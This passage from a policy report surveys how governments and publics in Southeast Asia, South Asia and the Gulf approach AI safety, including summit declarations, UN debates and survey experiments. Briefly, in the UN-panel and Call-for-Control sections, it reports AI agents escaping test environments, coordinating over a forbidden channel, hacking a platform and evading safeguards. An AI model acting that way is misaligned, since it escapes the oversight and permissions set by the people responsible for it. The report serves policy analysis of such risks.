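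The method is better at finding themes than at measuring opinion. The six sessions covered eleven countries, with about three panellists per country. Brunei and Laos, for example, shared one session in February 2025. People who join a discussion on AI safety probably care more about it than most officials do, and the organiser exists to promote the subject.

Chua and colleagues define AI safety broadly, as designing, governing and using AI in ways that prevent unintended harm. They draw their own distinction between "catastrophic" risks, such as extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and "societal" ones, such as misinformation and job losses. The roundtables suggest that most governments in the region use the word "safety" mainly for the societal risks, and that each emphasises those closest to its own problems.

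Cambodian panellists saw their country as a consumer of AI and considered AI's social risks the most pressing. In Myanmar and Timor-Leste, discussion centred on development, misinformation, deepfakes and cybercrime. Panellists on Singapore worried about AI-enabled scams because the city is a financial centre that is rapidly giving up cash. An official from any of these countries could sincerely support "AI safety" at an international meeting without having AGI in mind.

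Governments give safety less attention than growth partly because they are more certain about the economic benefits than about the science of advanced AI. They also have few staff and more basic problems, so they have little time for hypothetical systems. In Indonesia, for example, a cyberattack hit 282 government agencies in June 2024, and a year later they had recovered only 2% of the affected data. But panellists from Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia reported a growing view that responsible development depends on safety.

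Chua and colleagues make ten recommendations, four for ASEAN up to 2028 and six for national governments up to 2030. They want ASEAN to make members' approaches compatible without requiring identical laws, to deal pragmatically with the great powers, and to cooperate on training, research and catastrophic risks. They want governments to carry out existing policies, collect better data, simplify their institutions, address the risks of frontier AI and work with foreign partners. Most of these recommendations suit ASEAN's consensus method. Cooperation on catastrophic risks is the hardest because few members have the experts to assess them.

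### Official language and public worries

Official texts match public opinion best on scams and least on dependence.

| Concern | Public opinion | Official position |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fakes | Nearly half of the harms Singaporeans named were scams and other cybersecurity threats | Among ASEAN's six main risks of generative AI |
| Job loss | Net worry of +27 in Southeast Asia, the highest of any region | A long-term risk for ASEAN, but a subject of bills in the Philippines |
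| Over-dependence on AI | The top concern of professionals in six countries, at 53% | Not among ASEAN's six main risks |
| Loss of control | Hardly any separate national figures | A future risk for ASEAN, and a research subject in Singapore |

Scams are an easy subject for governments to agree on. They already harm voters and banks, the criminals are often abroad, and governments can oppose scams without criticising their own industries.

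In its expanded guide, ASEAN lists labour-market effects as a long-term systemic risk, alongside energy use, although many workers already fear for their jobs. Its main remedy is training, which may reassure a young programmer in Jakarta more than a 50-year-old call-centre agent in Manila. Job fears are highest in the Philippines, where legislators are also the most willing to regulate. This suggests that public worry can influence policy there, but the importance of outsourcing to the economy could explain both the fears and the willingness to regulate.

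Singapore's government was already supporting research on how to test and control advanced AI systems while its public worried mostly about scams and other everyday harms. Officials seem to be responding more to scientists, companies and other governments than to public demand.

Officials have less to offer people who fear depending on AI. Most of ASEAN's categories, such as fraud and data breaches, do not cover a clerk who can no longer write a report without a chatbot. Yet her dependence is a small version of the slow loss of control that the *Singapore Consensus* describes. Governments that encourage rapid adoption may be reluctant to present heavy use as a danger.

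ASEAN's member governments may be even more reluctant to discuss their own use of AI. Chua and colleagues report that Myanmar's Safe City project uses cameras that recognise faces and number plates, and that critics fear the military government uses them to find dissidents. An interviewee told Bernhardt and colleagues that Indonesia's authorities use AI to censor the internet, and that outsiders do not know which systems they have deployed. ASEAN works by consensus, so the governments responsible for such practices would have to agree to any common text on them.

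## What governments in South Asia and the Gulf say about advanced AI

Governments in South Asia and the Gulf talk more about access to AI than about its dangers. India wants the right to build its own models, Bangladesh wants affordable technology, and the richest Gulf states want to host and own part of the industry. Some governments also want people to stay in control of the most advanced systems. Pakistan has argued for this at the United Nations, and in September 2026 Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates called for mandatory testing of powerful models before release. Few of these governments have promised to do anything themselves.

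### India's rules at home

India has no general AI law or single AI regulator. It relies on the AI Governance Guidelines of 2025, which set out seven principles, or sutras, including "innovation over restraint". Bernhardt and colleagues find that the guidelines favour voluntary steps over rigid rules. India depends on an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute for oversight. The government announced the institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research centres.

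India's binding rules cover present harms. A 2023 act protects personal data, and rules from 2021 require online platforms to deal with harmful content, including deepfakes. A developer that released an AI agent without checking whether people could shut it down would probably be ignoring advice but not breaking the law.

One interviewee described India's approach to Bernhardt and colleagues as "innovation before governance". Others said India has many policy documents but has barely begun to carry them out, and that few officials understand AI well. They thought India was driven by a wish for independence from the great powers, competition with China and a fear of missing out.

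The interviewee who spoke of "innovation before governance" also said that India has no sovereignty "until you have the right to have GPUs and chips". GPUs are the specialised chips that developers use to train AI. A government that already has too few could see an international limit on training as another way to keep its country behind. These are the views of five people, not official policy, but India's foreign minister has made a similar argument abroad.

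### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain and the first in the Global South, and puts the investment it brought at $200 billion. The summit's declaration covers seven subjects, including skills, science, energy and economic growth.

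The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, covers access to AI in the most detail. Its signatories want AI to be affordable enough for every country to develop and use. They "take note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading AI resources more widely, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledge the charter without endorsing it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which is about two pages long.

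The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. In the closest passage, on "secure and trusted AI", the signatories agree that it is important to understand "potential security aspects" better. They also recognise the importance of voluntary measures led by industry, and a shared collection of tools and tests called the Trusted AI Commons. A government could use those tools to check a powerful model for dangerous behaviour, but the signatories do not call on any government to do so.

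The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 warned of catastrophic harm and "unintended issues of control". India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed it, and they also signed the 2026 declaration, which has no warning about losing control of AI.

This does not show that the six governments stopped worrying. A summit's host has a lot of influence over the text, and India wanted to discuss development. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as having "widened the lens" from the dangers of advanced models to uses that support growth and social inclusion. The wording may also have helped to win over the United States, which had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris in 2025. Both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi statement.

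By 24 February, 89 countries and two international organisations had joined the New Delhi Declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The countries include 14 of the 25 in Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Gulf. Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, Pakistan and Qatar are among the 11 not on the list. Pakistan's hostile relations with India probably explain its absence better than any disagreement about AI, since Pakistani officials also want wider access to the technology.

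Indian media presented the declaration as a national success. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the state broadcaster, called it evidence of a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) linked its principles to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's vision of AI. Both gave the impression that the world agreed with India, without explaining that countries had mostly agreed to take note of voluntary projects.

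Abroad, India puts more weight on sovereignty. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar defended at the UN "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and plans for using them. This position could allow international safety tests, but it would be harder to reconcile with an agreement that let foreign inspectors decide which models India may train.

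### Pakistan

Pakistani ministers have been much more direct about human control of AI. In September 2025, Defence Minister Khawaja Muhammad Asif told the UN Security Council that AI applications "without meaningful human control" should be prohibited (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI*, 2025). A year later, Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar called for human control of AI at another Council meeting and raised concerns about misinformation and cyberattacks (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). In November 2026, Pakistan told the Council that people must keep making the decisions about nuclear weapons (Geo News, *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race*, 2026).

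"Human control" in these speeches is often a military term. If a drone picks a target and fires without human approval, no person controls the attack, even if the drone does exactly what its designers intended. Loss of control in the researchers' sense would mean the drone acted against those intentions. The Pakistan Mission to the UN in Geneva combines the two ideas when it asks, in its *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, how far humans will still hold the "off switch" once AI reaches the battlefield.

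Pakistan has reason to raise weapons first when it discusses AI. Both Pakistan and India have nuclear arms, and their armies have little time to check whether an alarm is real. Pakistan also had a seat on the UN Security Council in 2025 and 2026, which gave its ministers more chances to speak about AI and war than ministers from most other countries in these regions had.

Pakistan's position on slowing AI down is more complicated. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Dar takes calls to pace the development of advanced AI seriously, but has warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If an agreement allowed only licensed companies to train the largest models, and only American and Chinese companies could afford to meet the conditions, AI might become safer, but Pakistan would depend on those companies permanently. Dar objects to this kind of outcome rather than to safety measures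 as such.

Dar also told the Council that AI must not become "another facet of ongoing arms race", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). He backed a Chinese-led AI cooperation initiative, so Pakistan may more readily accept limits Beijing helps write than limits from Washington.

At home, Pakistan's government talks more about jobs and skills. In July 2025 the cabinet approved a national AI policy with a target of training a million people by 2030. But Pakistanis also hear about the UN speeches, because the state news agency reports them and private outlets such as The Express Tribune and Geo News republish its stories.

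### Bangladesh and Sri Lanka

Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, warned the General Assembly about exclusion from AI. "We do not want today's digital divide to become tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide", he said, according to Jahangir and Hendrix, and he asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo had said nearly the same thing the day before. The phrase seems to be common among poorer countries at the UN, so it shows Bangladesh's position in that debate but little about what its government thinks of AGI.

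Evidence on Sri Lanka is thinner. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did Bhutan, the Maldives and Nepal, but a government could endorse it without having any view on the most advanced systems.

### The Gulf states as owners and hosts

The Emirati and Saudi national AI strategies are poor guides to what either government thinks about AGI. They date from 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT, and treat AI largely as a way to make the economy less dependent on oil.

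Gulf governments' investments are a better guide to their ambitions than their statements. These governments now own small stakes in companies that are trying to build AGI. MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. That same month, Saudi Arabia set up an AI company, Humain, which later agreed to build a data centre for Elon Musk's xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025.

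This gives them a financial interest in fast development. Mandatory testing before a model's release might delay an investor's income by a few weeks, but a long pause would cost much more. If chips stay useful for about five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes a fifth of their working life. If the pause applied only to training, owners could reduce the loss by using the chips to run existing models. A government in this position could therefore sincerely support tests and incident reports and still resist a pause.

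The United Arab Emirates' public statements on AI have differed by audience. Speaking to investors and executives at a business forum in Abu Dhabi in 2023, the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, compared excessive regulation to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on the printing press, which he blamed for the region falling behind. Addressing other governments in September 2026, Foreign Minister Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal launched by Norway and Finland.

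The appeal goes further than the New Delhi Declaration. The appeal's signatories note that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. They want AI to stay under "human direction, oversight and control" and call for mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

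The appeal is mostly a set of requests. It calls on companies to adopt "mandatory" testing but does not name an authority that would require it, and the Emirates did not promise to pass a law requiring it. Meetings held when AI crosses a threshold could matter a great deal, but the signatories agreed only to explore the institution that would hold them.

Gulf governments have some bargaining power over American developers, who need money, electricity and places to build. A host government could, for example, ask a company to report serious incidents at its data centre. But Washington can limit the Gulf's supply of chips through export controls. In November 2025, it approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and Humain. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment as it strengthened its ties with Microsoft. The best-known conditions on these deals concern China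 rather than the safety of AI models. Gulf funds also hold only small stakes in the developers, and small shareholders usually cannot dictate how a company tests its products.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar did not sign the September appeal. Bahrain did, although it has much less money invested in AI than its neighbours. Bahrain took a Security Council seat in January 2026, which may have drawn its diplomats into the debate on AI risk. There is little evidence for Kuwait and Oman beyond Oman's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration.

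### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two AI bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who do not represent their governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where every member state can speak.

The Dialogue followed a series of UN meetings in September 2025 on AI's benefits and risks. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes those meetings as part of a major effort to consider possible curbs on the technology. The Dialogue's first full session was in Geneva in July 2026, and Dar welcomed it on Pakistan's behalf. The second will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

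The panel published a preliminary report in 2026. In response, Secretary-General António Guterres argued for more research on how people use AI around the world, saying that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand" (Stuff, 2026). Such research could be especially useful to countries such as Nepal or Oman, which have few AI researchers and would otherwise depend on what developers tell them.

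The panel has also examined a real case from July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to use, and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the panel described the incident in detail as world leaders gathered in New York that September. Although people regained control of the agents, governments could no longer treat such escapes as purely theoretical.

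AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier. But the count includes any mention of AI, so Bangladesh's request for affordable technology would count the same as a warning about machines that resist shutdown.

On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as three major threats. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in support of international cooperation on testing, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global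 governance". Any country that wants binding UN rules will therefore have to overcome American opposition or go ahead without the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

### The Secretary-General's call

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Participants supported an international effort to keep the most advanced models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of computing power so that every country could have a basic share.

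The proposal addresses the Pakistani and Bangladeshi objection that safety measures could shut poorer countries out. A government that gets access to chips through such a pool would risk losing that access if it ignored the rules. But someone would have to pay for the chips, and the summit's closing appeal only urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more.

Guterres gave more detail at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to agree on minimum standards for the most advanced systems and on common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. Pakistan made its statement on nuclear weapons during this debate.

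The call is a proposal, so governments have nothing to sign yet. The one-year deadline may also be too short, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it. The US government has already chosen another approach. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump brought together technology executives in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

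### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 comes closer to a commitment. The governments and companies that signed it promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, and they named loss of control among the risks it should cover. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results. Developers promised to be able to shut down models they control, including during training, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

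Bahrain is the only signatory of the Paris Call from Southeast Asia, South Asia or the Gulf. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the first six states to sign. By the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Dutch government listed nine signatories. The Call was still open to others.

Most of the promises about building and testing models would matter little in Bahrain, which has no leading developer. The signatory governments' promise to offer whistleblowers secure channels for reporting serious AI risks without fear of retaliation could matter more. Bahrain's monarchy punishes dissent, so offering these channels would be a real change, and outsiders could check whether it happened.

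Companies' promises can also apply in countries that did not sign. OpenAI and Microsoft both signed, and a promise to be able to shut down models would presumably cover a model that OpenAI runs in Abu Dhabi as well as one in Texas. The Emirati government would have no duty to check that OpenAI kept the promise, though.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks enforcement power. The text sets no deadlines or penalties, and developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Nichols (2026) points out in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

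### Who signed what

The table shows which of the 25 countries joined each text or could take part in each UN process. The 2026 lists date from February (New Delhi), September (the Call for Control) and 10 November (Paris).

| Text or process | Main subject | Southeast Asia | South Asia | Gulf | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Catastrophic harm and control of the most capable models | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | India | Saudi Arabia, UAE | Both |
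| UN panel and Global Dialogue, created 2025 | Shared evidence and discussion | Dialogue open to all | Dialogue open to all | Dialogue open to all | Dialogue open to both |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Access, development and voluntary cooperation | Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore | Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, Maldives, Nepal, Sri Lanka | Oman, Saudi Arabia, UAE | Both |
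| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Testing, incident reports and a possible international institution | Singapore | None | Bahrain, UAE | Neither |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Evaluation, shutdown and early warning | None | None | Bahrain | Neither |
| Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | A global framework within a year | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign |

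Ten of the 25 countries signed none of these texts: Afghanistan, Brunei, Kuwait, Laos, Malaysia, Pakistan, Qatar, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. But signatures are a poor measure of concern, since Pakistan has spoken about human control at the Security Council at least three times and Malaysia hosts the secretariat of ASEAN's AI safety network.

The short lists for the two autumn texts do not show that these regions are unusually reluctant. The 25 countries signed at about the same rate as the other 168 UN members:

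- For the New Delhi Declaration, 14 of 25 (56%) signed, compared with 75 of 168 elsewhere (45%).
- For the Call for Control, 3 of 25 (12%) signed, compared with 17 of 168 (10%).
- For the Paris Call, 1 of 25 (4%) signed, compared with 8 of 168 (5%).

Support is much smaller when measured by population or market size. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh have most of the people in these regions, and none signed either autumn text. The three countries that signed are small and rich by comparison, although the Emirates' data centres and Singapore's testing work make those two more important to an agreement than their size suggests.

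Fewer governments signed the more demanding texts, both in these regions and worldwide, but the texts differed in other ways too. India could collect endorsements throughout a summit, while Norway and Finland launched their appeal with only 22 leaders. A government that didn't sign may not have been invited, or its lawyers may have needed more time.

None of these texts is legally binding, but some promises are easier to check than others. Nobody can show that a government has failed to "take note" of a charter. The Call for Control mostly asks others to act, so the Emirates could meet its own commitment through public statements alone. It could show more commitment by requiring developers at the Abu Dhabi data centre to report serious incidents, or by supporting an international institution when the Global Dialogue meets in May 2027.

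## What rules people would support, and whom they trust to make them

In December 2025, Indians in an experiment on AI rules preferred international rules to national ones, although their government stresses each country's right to shape its own AI. They also slightly preferred safety to innovation. No comparable experiment seems to exist for any country in Southeast Asia or the Gulf. Face-to-face polling shows that Indians and Indonesians trust their own countries to regulate AI far more than most publics trust theirs.

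### How a conjoint experiment works

If a pollster asks whether AI should be safe, almost everyone says yes. A conjoint experiment makes people choose between two proposals that each combine several features, so they cannot simply agree with everything. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used pairs such as this one:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
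| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety, trust the government or dislike foreign rules. To separate these reasons, the researchers randomly vary the features across thousands of pairs of proposals, so safety appears as often with national rules as with international ones, and as often with governments as with firms. If people still choose the safety proposals more often, safety itself must be the reason.

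The main result for each feature is its marginal mean, which is how often people chose a proposal with that feature, averaged over the other features. People chose one proposal from every pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. Across the whole experiment, the marginal mean was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation.

That gap understates how often safety wins a direct contest. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice revealed nothing about safety and the average was bound to be 50%. The share who chose safety when the other proposal offered innovation, *p*, follows from the remaining 57%:

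0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *p* = 56%, so *p* ≈ 61%

### Results in seven countries

The survey company Dynata put nine pairs to each of 14,239 adults from its online panels. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. People read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in each area before they chose.

The table shows the difference between marginal means, in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred technology firms or national rules. The last column shows people's average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

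| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 4.77 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 | 5.59 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 5.28 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 | 5.07 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 5.40 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 5.30 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.54 |
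| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.28 |

Five of the country results are too small to rule out chance. They are the preferences for safety in China and India, for government in India, for firms in South Africa and for international rules in the United States.

Safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other features. The preference for it was similar for warfare, the workplace and policing, at 12 to 14 points. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5 points compared with about 2 for each of the other areas, presumably because one country's rules cannot protect it from another country's weapons.

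The section on warfare also came closest to addressing loss of control, because the introduction mentioned weapons that operate "with limited or no human oversight". None of the proposals dealt with AGI or superintelligence. Respondents could have taken "AI harms" to mean a lost job or a wrongful arrest as easily as a system that resists correction, so the safety result does not show support for limits on the most advanced models.

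These preferences may also have changed since the interviews, which took place before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. People who considered AI risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, and Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with nuclear power, where accidents have shifted opinion on regulation.

### India

India's preference for safety is small and uncertain. The estimate is 3.0 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.2 points, so the true figure could be zero or as high as 6. The paper's main text lists India among the countries that prefer safety, but according to the appendix, the result falls just short of statistical significance. In a direct choice between safety and innovation, Indian respondents would have picked safety about 53% of the time.

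The preference for international rules is firmer, at 5.4 points with a margin of 2.8. Only South Africa's was larger. Adding up the effects of the three features gives an estimate of how often people would choose a particular combination:

| Proposal | India | All seven countries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, government, international | 55% | 59% |
| Innovation, government, international | 52% | 47% |
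| Safety, government, national | 50% | 56% |
| Innovation, technology firms, national | 45% | 41% |

Indian respondents rank the same proposals first and last as respondents in the full sample, but the two groups differ on the middle two. In the full sample, a national safety rule is much more popular than an international rule that promotes innovation. In India the international rule is slightly ahead, but within the margin of error. An international agreement that offered India access to technology as well as protection might therefore be more popular there than one that offered protection alone.

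Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care less about safety because both countries have large AI sectors and still put great weight on economic growth. That is plausible, but a need for growth cannot be the whole explanation, because South Africans preferred safety by 14 points despite very high unemployment.

Careless answers could also have shrunk the Indian result, because people who choose at random pull every result towards 50%. The survey asked people to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources, and 53% of the Indian sample failed this test, the highest rate in any country. Even if everyone who failed chose at random, the safety preference among the remaining 47% would be about 6 points (3.0 divided by 0.47), still only half the average for all seven countries. In the United States, 44% failed, yet the preference for safety was strong.

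The sample's education mix is a bigger problem. Only 5% of the Indian respondents, or about 107 people, were in the lowest education group, while 58% had a degree or expected to get one. Dynata gave less educated people extra weight to compensate, and one person's answers could count as much as those of 62 others, so a few unusual respondents could move the national figure. Without the weights, the preferences for safety and for government both become statistically significant, but the results then mainly describe educated Indians who answer online surveys.

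Support for regulation in general was lower in India than in any of the other six countries, though its average of 4.77 was still above the midpoint of 4. India ranked lowest even though people answered by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, a format in which Indian samples often agree readily. Indian answers were also the most spread out, with many people strongly wanting regulation and others not wanting it at all.

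Indian respondents seem more willing than their government to accept limits on sovereignty. Agreement that their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its sovereignty was relatively high in India and Brazil. Jaishankar, by contrast, used his UN speech to defend each nation's right to its own AI models and plans. The two positions are not quite opposites, because the survey described international rules as ones "agreed internationally by many countries", which India would presumably help to write. It did not mention foreign inspectors or a cap on India's use of computing power.

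Officials' views may also differ from the public's because of their income, education and jobs. Across the seven countries, the preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller among people with a high income, a degree-level education and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. The better-off group preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies. If Indian officials resemble this group, they may want to regulate AI companies but not to slow them down.

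### What an international agreement should include

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv asked about international agreements in more detail in an earlier experiment, *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. They surveyed 45,135 adults online in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. They have presented the results in slides but do not seem to have published a full paper.

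The proposals varied in four ways:

- **Membership:** 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries
- **Authorship:** the UN, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together
- **Enforcement:** global, by a group of countries, by each country at home, or none
- **Subject:** user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general

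For example, one person might have to choose between a UN agreement on weapons that has 160 members and is enforced globally, and an American agreement on user data that has 40 members and is not enforced.

Broad membership had the largest effect on support. People in all six countries preferred proposals written by the UN, including Indians, who could have favoured those written by India and Brazil. People also strongly supported enforcement of some kind, although Gallego and colleagues had expected that some publics might resist it to protect their sovereignty.

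The agreements governments have reached fall well short of these preferences. The Call for Control and the Paris Call each had far fewer than 40 signatory states, the smallest number the experiment tested. The New Delhi Declaration had 89, but it is voluntary. The experiment compared proposals only with one another, not with having no agreement, so it does not show that people would reject the existing texts.

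People's fears did not predict which agreements they would support. When Gallego and colleagues asked people to rank seven risks, autonomous weapons and job losses were most often the top concern, but proposals to protect user data won more support than proposals on either. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that people may expect rules to work better for protecting privacy than for limiting weapons or saving jobs.

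Existential risk seems to have ranked fourth of the seven concerns across the six countries. The slides show national results only in charts, which appear to list the countries from lowest to highest. If so, Indians were the second least likely, after the Japanese, to name existential risk as their top concern, and the most likely to name job losses, privacy or discrimination. That would fit Gallup International's survey, in which fears about jobs were high in India. People could choose only one top concern, so this result would not mean that Indians dismiss existential risk.

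### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew's 2025 survey asked how much people trust their own country, the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. For India and Indonesia, Poushter and colleagues report these shares with a lot of trust or some trust:

| Regulator | India | Indonesia | Median of 25 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 89% | 74% | 55% |
| United States | 64% | 54% | 37% |
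| European Union | 44% | 58% | 53% |
| China | 27% | 64% | 27% |

In India, 89% of people trusted their own country, the highest share in any country surveyed. 71% of Indians trusted it "a lot", and only 4% had little or no trust. Trust was milder in Indonesia, where 28% trusted their country a lot and 46% somewhat.

Many Indians must have been expressing trust in their country rather than judging how it handles AI. Although 89% trusted India to regulate AI, only 46% had heard or read anything about AI, so at least 43% trusted India to regulate something they had not reported hearing of. In Indonesia the equivalent figure is at least 20%. The question also named the country, not the government, so national pride could have raised the answers.

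The Indonesian figure is still unlikely to be an accident of one survey's method, because Ipsos's online survey that year found almost the same result, 76%. The Ipsos figure for Singapore was 81%. Even among Indonesians who were more concerned than excited about AI, 69% in Pew's survey trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 81% of those who were more excited.

People can have high trust in the state without wanting it to take over from companies. In the December 2025 experiment, Indians had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people in most of their seven countries had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, and the difference was especially large in India and South Africa. This finding and Pew's 89% can both be true, because someone can trust both and trust companies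 more. The samples also differed greatly, because Pew reached villagers at home and Dynata reached mostly educated people online.

People's trust in their own government could help or hinder an international agreement on AI. Those who trust their government may accept whatever it signs, but they may also see little need for international rules if they believe their own officials have AI under control. The Indian results fit the first possibility better, since Indians expressed very high trust in their own country and also preferred international rules, although the two findings come from different respondents.

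Indians and Indonesians differ most in how much they trust China. Half of Indians (51%) had little or no trust in China as a regulator, including 41% who had none. India and China are rivals with a disputed border. Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* found a similar pattern in parallel surveys of Americans and Chinese, who each trusted their own government most and the other's least. Indonesians trusted China more than the United States, in line with their warmer view of China generally.

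Indians' lower trust in the European Union partly reflects a lack of opinion, since 31% were unsure or gave no answer. Among those who gave an opinion, 64% trusted the EU, 79% the United States and 35% China. Many Indians may know little about the EU, even though its AI law is among the strictest in the world.

Indians would therefore, at first, trust an agreement led by the US more than one led by China, while Indonesians would trust the Chinese-led one more. Pew did not ask about the UN. Gallego and colleagues found that Indians preferred rules written by the UN, but their experiment did not include Indonesia, so it cannot show whether the UN would be acceptable to people in both countries.

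These surveys do not measure whether people in Pakistan, which has backed China's AI initiative, or the Gulf states, which depend on American chips, trust foreign regulators. They might rank the powers quite differently than Indians or Indonesians do.

### Rules that cost something

It is easy to support regulation when it requires no sacrifice. Choosing safety over innovation does involve some sacrifice, but neither conjoint experiment gave any proposal a specific drawback, such as higher bills, fewer data-centre jobs or a year's wait for a better medical tool. People also knew that their choices were hypothetical.

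Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, surveyed people in the same six countries between April and August 2024. They tested whether support for regulation changed when people read arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation, or alternatives to government rules. All three could affect support, but in most policy areas, mentioning the costs lowered support more than either of the other arguments changed it.

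This matters particularly in countries that are competing for AI investment. A Malaysian who favours international testing of powerful models may feel differently if a minister tells her that a company will build its next data centre in Thailand because Thailand has no such rule. Opponents of regulation will make this argument in any real debate, so the experiments probably overstate how much support a strict agreement would keep. Nobody has tested this effect in Malaysia, so its size there is unknown.

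Experiments could measure this directly by adding a downside to each proposal as one more randomly varied feature, for example a delay of one month, six months or two years before new AI products arrive. They could also include the measures that safety researchers discuss, such as inspections of data centres or a pause in training. The existing results are about general aims, and a person who wants "safety" may have no view on any of these measures.

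### Which warnings move people

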